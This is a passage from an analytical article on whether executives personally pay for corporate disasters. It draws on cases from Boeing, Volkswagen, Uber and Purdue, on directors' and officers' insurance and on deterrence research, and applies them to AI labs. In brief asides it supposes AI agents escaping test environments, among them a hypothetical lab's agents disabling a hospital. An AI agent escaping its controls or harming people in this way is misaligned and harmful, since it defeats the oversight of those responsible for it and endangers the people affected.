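| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot | Fraud | Jury acquitted him | No penalty |
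| | | Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | Misleading investors | Settlement, no admission | Muilenburg, $1 million |
| | | Directors | Duty of oversight | $237.5 million settlement | Insurers |
| Purdue Pharma and opioids | Addiction and deaths in an epidemic with many causes | Three senior executives | Misbranding, as responsible corporate officers | Guilty pleas in 2007, probation | The three agreed to pay $34.5 million |
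| | | Sackler family, owners and former directors | Civil claims | Settlement, no criminal charges | The family, about $6.5 billion over 15 years |
| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Data on tens of millions of users | Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders | Duty of oversight | $190 million settlement | Insurers |
| Uber data breach, 2016 | Data on 57 million people | Joe Sullivan, chief security officer | Obstruction, concealing a felony | Three years' probation, $50,000 fine | Sullivan |
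| SolarWinds hack, 2020 | Intruders in US agencies and companies | Tim Brown, head of security | Securities fraud | SEC dropped the case in 2025 | No penalty |

### How prosecutors reached Parnell and Blankenship

Stewart Parnell ran a small company and put his orders in writing. His customers wanted certificates showing that a laboratory had tested his peanut products for salmonella. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, Parnell and three others fabricated certificates for food that had not been tested or had failed. When an employee emailed him that some results were late, he answered "just ship it". He also misled federal inspectors investigating a salmonella outbreak.

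Prosecutors never charged Parnell with killing or sickening anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015). They charged him with defrauding the companies that bought his peanuts, so the jury didn't have to trace a death to a particular shipment. The link to the victims mattered only at sentencing, where the standard of proof is lower and the judge found that Parnell's conduct had caused their illnesses. Prosecutors looking at an AI lab could use fraud charges to avoid the same problem of causation, but they would have to prove a lie to someone who relied on it.

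Don Blankenship's company, Massey, was much larger, but he also managed it closely. Prosecutors showed that he received frequent production reports from the mine, and they played recordings he had secretly made of his own phone calls. The jury convicted him of conspiring to violate safety standards and acquitted him of felonies that could have brought 30 years in prison, according to Associated Press' *Ex-coal exec Blankenship sentenced to year in prison* (2016). Some of those felonies concerned what Massey told investors about safety after the explosion. Congress had made wilful breaches of mine-safety rules a misdemeanour, so the judge could give him no more than a year. She also refused to order restitution, although prosecutors wanted $28 million for the company that had bought Massey (Associated Press' *Ex-coal CEO gets 1 year in prison for deadly mine blast* (2016)).

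In 2007 Purdue's president, top lawyer and former medical chief pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over the misleading marketing of OxyContin, without admitting that they knew about it. The responsible corporate officer doctrine made this possible because it doesn't require proof of knowledge, which Parnell's emails provided in the Georgia case. Massachusetts later alleged that the Sacklers had Purdue pay two of the executives millions of dollars after their pleas. If so, the payments softened a penalty that was supposed to be personal.

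### Where the blame stopped lower down

When American regulators asked Oliver Schmidt directly about Volkswagen's emissions, he hid the software from them. "Every time he chose to lie," a prosecutor told the court (Fortune, 2017). Schmidt pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 84 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*). He was also unlucky, because the FBI caught him at an American airport on his way home from a holiday. Five of the eight Volkswagen executives whom American prosecutors had charged by then remained at large.

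American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, in 2018, but he has never appeared in an American court because he stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. German prosecutors put him on trial, but the court provisionally ended the case in July 2025 because he was too ill. He denies any criminal responsibility, and Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* maintains that no member of the management board knew about the software before the summer of 2015. In May 2025 the court convicted four less senior managers of fraud; they regard themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, according to dpa's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. The last large trial, of seven former managers and staff, opened on 24 November 2026, and hearings are planned until December 2028 (AWP's *VW-Dieselaffäre*).

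Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's Audi subsidiary, has a final conviction. He admitted that he had let Audi keep selling suspect cars after the scandal broke. He received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million, according to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. Because he was convicted over those later sales, prosecutors did not have to prove that he had known about the software from the start.

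At Boeing, prosecutors charged only Mark Forkner, a pilot whom they accused of deceiving regulators about the flight-control software involved in both 737 Max crashes. The Justice Department had said in 2021 that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct, according to Reuters (2022). A senior Boeing engineer's testimony failed to convince jurors that Forkner had known the details of a crucial change, and they acquitted him in under two hours. His lawyer complained that prosecutors were "blaming one mid-level person" for a huge corporate and regulatory failure (AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*).

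The Securities and Exchange Commission did take action against Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. After the first crash, he edited and approved a press release that assured readers the plane was safe. According to the SEC (2022), the release omitted that an internal review had found an "airplane safety issue". The agency accused him only of negligence, so it didn't have to show that he meant to deceive anyone. He paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. He had left Boeing with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits.

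The Deepwater Horizon prosecutions failed largely because the available charges did not fit the facts. Prosecutors charged the two well-site managers under an old statute on deaths caused by ships' officers and crew, but an appeals court held that their work on the rig did not count as running a ship, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*. Prosecutors then dropped the ordinary manslaughter charges because they could not meet the standard of gross negligence. They never charged anyone in BP's onshore chain of command for the well (Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016)). A jury acquitted David Rainey, the highest-ranking BP executive charged, of lying about the size of the spill.

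Two cases closer to the AI industry involved corporate security chiefs. Hackers took data from Uber in 2016 while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had the hackers paid $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, got them to sign confidentiality agreements, and hid the breach from the commission. A jury convicted him in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The trial judge asked why prosecutors had not also charged the former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, who knew of the payment. The SEC accused Tim Brown, the security chief of SolarWinds, of overstating the company's security, though he had hidden nothing comparable from an investigator. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

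A larger set of cases suggests that this pattern is common. Law professor Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined about 300 agreements in which American companies avoided a conviction by settling with federal prosecutors between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, and most of those people were not top executives. Garrett could not tell how often an individual had committed a crime in the other cases, and in some perhaps nobody had.

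### Charter, company and insurer

A Delaware company can protect its leaders from money judgments in three ways.

The first is exculpation, the charter clause that excuses leaders from damages for carelessness. It covers only duties to the company and its shareholders, and it excludes bad faith, improper personal profit and derivative suits against officers.

The company can also indemnify its executives. If an outsider sues, the company may pay the legal costs and the judgment, provided the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed he or she was serving the company. In a derivative suit it may pay only the legal costs, because any damages go to the company itself. Companies usually advance the costs during the case if the executive promises to repay them should he or she turn out not to be entitled to indemnification. In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered Massey's new owner to resume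 paying for Blankenship's criminal defence.

The third protection, directors' and officers' insurance, normally excludes deliberate fraud, but only after a final ruling that it occurred.

Suppose shareholders of Fenwick AI, the imaginary lab whose agents disabled a hospital, sue its chief executive, Priya Nair, for ignoring three earlier escapes and win $100 million for the company. Fenwick has $80 million of insurance, but her defence has already used $15 million of it, leaving $65 million.

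| How the case ends | Charter | Fenwick pays | Insurers pay | Nair pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment for gross negligence | No protection for an officer | Nothing | $65 million | $35 million |
| Judgment for deliberate concealment | No protection | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million |
| Settlement for $65 million before judgment | Not relevant | Nothing | $65 million | Nothing |

Both sides have good reason to choose the last row. Nair keeps her savings, and the shareholders' lawyers are sure of getting $65 million. If the lawyers instead proved that she acted deliberately, the insurers would not have to pay, and the lawyers could collect only from her. Fenwick's outside directors would owe nothing in any row if they were merely careless, because the charter protects them.

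If the hospital had won the $100 million from Nair directly, the charter would not protect her, but Fenwick could pay the whole sum as long as she had acted in good faith. Similarly, if Adam Raine's parents won damages from Sam Altman, OpenAI could pay them. Directors' and officers' policies usually exclude claims for bodily injury, so any insurance money would more likely come from the company's general liability cover.

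State law also affects what insurers may pay. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Delaware public policy does not forbid insurance against fraud. The case involved the chief executive of Dole, a food company incorporated in Delaware and based in California. California bars insurers from covering wilful wrongs, so the leaders of a lab in San Francisco would prefer Delaware law to govern their policies.

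The two largest oversight settlements in the table followed this logic. Under Boeing's agreement, nobody "other than the Insurers" had any obligation to pay, as quoted in The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The company also agreed to appoint an ombudsman for employees' concerns and a director with safety experience. In the Facebook case, shareholders had sought $8 billion from Mark Zuckerberg and ten others, who denied the allegations. The case settled on the second day of trial for $190 million, all of it covered by insurance, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*.

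Since 2009, Germany has required members of a management board to bear at least 10% of any loss covered by their company's liability insurance, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their annual fixed salary, though they can buy their own insurance for that share. After Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal, its former chief executive Martin Winterkorn paid €11.2 million and former Audi chief executive Rupert Stadler paid €4.1 million, while insurers paid about €270 million. Winterkorn's payment was less than 0.5% of the €2.5 billion in damage that Volkswagen attributes to him, a figure reported by MarketBeat (2026). Volkswagen also promised to cover certain claims that outsiders might bring against the two men, according to Fassbach (2025).

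In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down shareholders' approval of the insurers' part of that deal. Volkswagen had not told shareholders in advance that it freed most other executives from liability (Insurance Journal (2025)). The company negotiated a replacement worth about €278 million, and shareholders approved it in June 2026.

### How often directors pay from their own pockets

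*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in the 25 years from 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning directors who do not work there, had personally paid damages or a settlement. The three searched court decisions and news reports, and asked lawyers and insurers about unpublicized settlements. At WorldCom, 12 directors paid about $25 million between them, and at Enron ten paid $13 million. Directors mostly paid when the company was insolvent, its insurance was too small and they were rich.

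The study covers outside directors, so it is a poor guide to what a chief executive would pay. Outside directors attend a few meetings a year and rarely make the decision that causes a disaster or sign the misleading press release. The three researchers may have missed some secret payments, but only a great many would change their conclusion.

Klausner, Jason Hegland and Matthew Goforth (2013) found that officers, too, seldom contributed to settlements of securities class actions. But Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom federal authorities had held responsible for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and 28% faced criminal charges. Those who went to prison received sentences averaging 4.3 years. The sample includes only people the authorities had already pursued, so it can't show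 how many others escaped. It does show that executives may lose a great deal even when insurers pay the settlement.

Chief executives are also more likely to pay when the misconduct was their own. In 2019 the casino founder Steve Wynn paid $20 million toward a derivative settlement over allegations, which he denied, that he had sexually harassed employees. Insurers paid another $21 million.

The Sacklers paid more than anyone else in the table because they had taken so much out of the company. They withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue in the years before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. They offered several billion dollars to settle, on the condition that the bankruptcy court block all opioid lawsuits against them, including suits by victims who rejected the deal. The Supreme Court rejected this arrangement by five votes to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), holding that bankruptcy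 law does not let a court block claims against people who are not bankrupt themselves without the claimants' consent. Under a new plan, which a judge approved in November 2025, the family pays more, and victims who don't agree to give up their claims can still sue.

### Insurers and AI

Some insurers are trying to avoid AI claims altogether. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for directors' and officers' policies, among others, that removes cover for any claim based on the use, deployment or development of AI. An ordinary company could accept that exclusion, but an AI lab would lose cover for nearly everything worth insuring. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers, however, sell policies designed to cover losses from faulty AI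 systems.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than Anthropic's shareholders could claim under Section 11 if its shares fell $1 below their offering price.

Insurance exclusions would expose executives most in derivative suits, because in other cases a rich company can pay in the insurer's place. Since 2022, however, Delaware has allowed a company to use its own insurance subsidiary, known as a captive, to cover leaders it could not indemnify directly. The captive may not pay for deliberate fraud or personal profit that a court has established. A lab with billions in cash could therefore protect a merely careless chief executive even if every outside insurer refused.

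### Whether the threat changes conduct

The best study of personal liability is of nineteenth-century bankers. In New England a husband's creditors could seize much of his wife's property until states passed laws protecting the property of women who married later. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, compares bankers who married before these laws with those who married after, whose families had less to lose. Banks run by men who married after the laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife came from a wealthy family.

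Koudijs and colleagues give good reason to think that managers take fewer risks when their own households would suffer. But men choose when to marry, so the bankers who married later may have differed in other ways. The banks were also small, and most of their managers had no insurance or indemnification. A modern executive who has both is more like the bankers who married later.

Research on companies has found something similar. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) compared affected and unaffected subsidiaries and found that the ruling increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because companies spent less on controlling pollution. The ruling did not change managers' personal liability.

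After the Upper Big Branch explosion, Congress required mining companies with listed securities to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) treated this as a natural experiment and compared these companies' mines with mines that the rule did not cover. They found that safety citations fell by 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by about 0.9%. Executives certify the financial reports, so fear of personal liability may have contributed, but so may pressure from investors who had never looked at the records before.

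People may also respond to personal liability by changing how they misbehave. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) studied American companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began to require signed certificates. Companies manipulated accounting estimates less after the Act, but they increasingly met their profit targets by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study can't isolate the effect of the signatures, because Enron and its auditor had just collapsed and Congress had changed many rules at once. Still, an AI executive who must certify every escape could similarly order fewer of the tests that reveal escapes.

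Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of what deters corporate crime and found little support for relying on any single measure. Combinations, such as inspections with penalties, worked better. Few of the studies examined prison terms for chief executives, which are too rare for useful statistics. Whether prison deters chief executives must therefore be inferred mostly from bankers and mid-sized firms, and from the efforts of rich defendants such as the DeCosters to stay out of prison.

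### Which precedents fit an AI lab

Sullivan's conviction is the precedent that applies most directly to AI. He hid a security breach during an open federal investigation, and prosecutors did not have to prove that his choices caused the breach. Several states are investigating OpenAI, and their laws also punish obstruction. An executive who learned of another escape and deliberately hid it from investigators would run the same risk as Sullivan. California's complaint about redacted messages falls well short of such concealment, since a company may contest a subpoena, and OpenAI denies stonewalling.

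Muilenburg's settlement is most relevant to Anthropic and SpaceX, which have public shareholders. If the chief executive of either company publicly vouched for its test environments after an escape, when an internal review had found problems with them, the SEC could bring a case much like the Boeing one. Stadler's conviction suggests a similar danger for any leader who has kept testing in the same way since the Hugging Face intrusion.

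The peanut and mining cases fit AI much less well, because AI has no equivalent of a laboratory test for salmonella in peanut butter, or of the hundreds of violations that federal inspectors had written up at Upper Big Branch before it exploded. Prosecutors who stretch an older law to cover escaped agents could lose, as they did over Deepwater Horizon, and also be embarrassed at having charged the on-call staff.

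Parnell's case is also misleading because his company was small. He could order a shipment himself, whereas the head of a frontier lab acts through layers of managers. However, Blankenship would probably have avoided prison if he had not recorded himself, and AI companies do much of their work in chat channels and shared documents, which may preserve more of what a leader knew than Massey's or Boeing's paperwork did.

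Investors alleged that Facebook's board agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission partly to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified that there "wasn't any indication" that Zuckerberg was personally involved in the privacy failures and that the directors considered him essential to the business (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*). The case settled before the court ruled on the allegation. An AI lab's board could likewise offer a state more money to leave its founder out of a case, and an attorney general who believed that personal liability deters misconduct would have to turn that money down.
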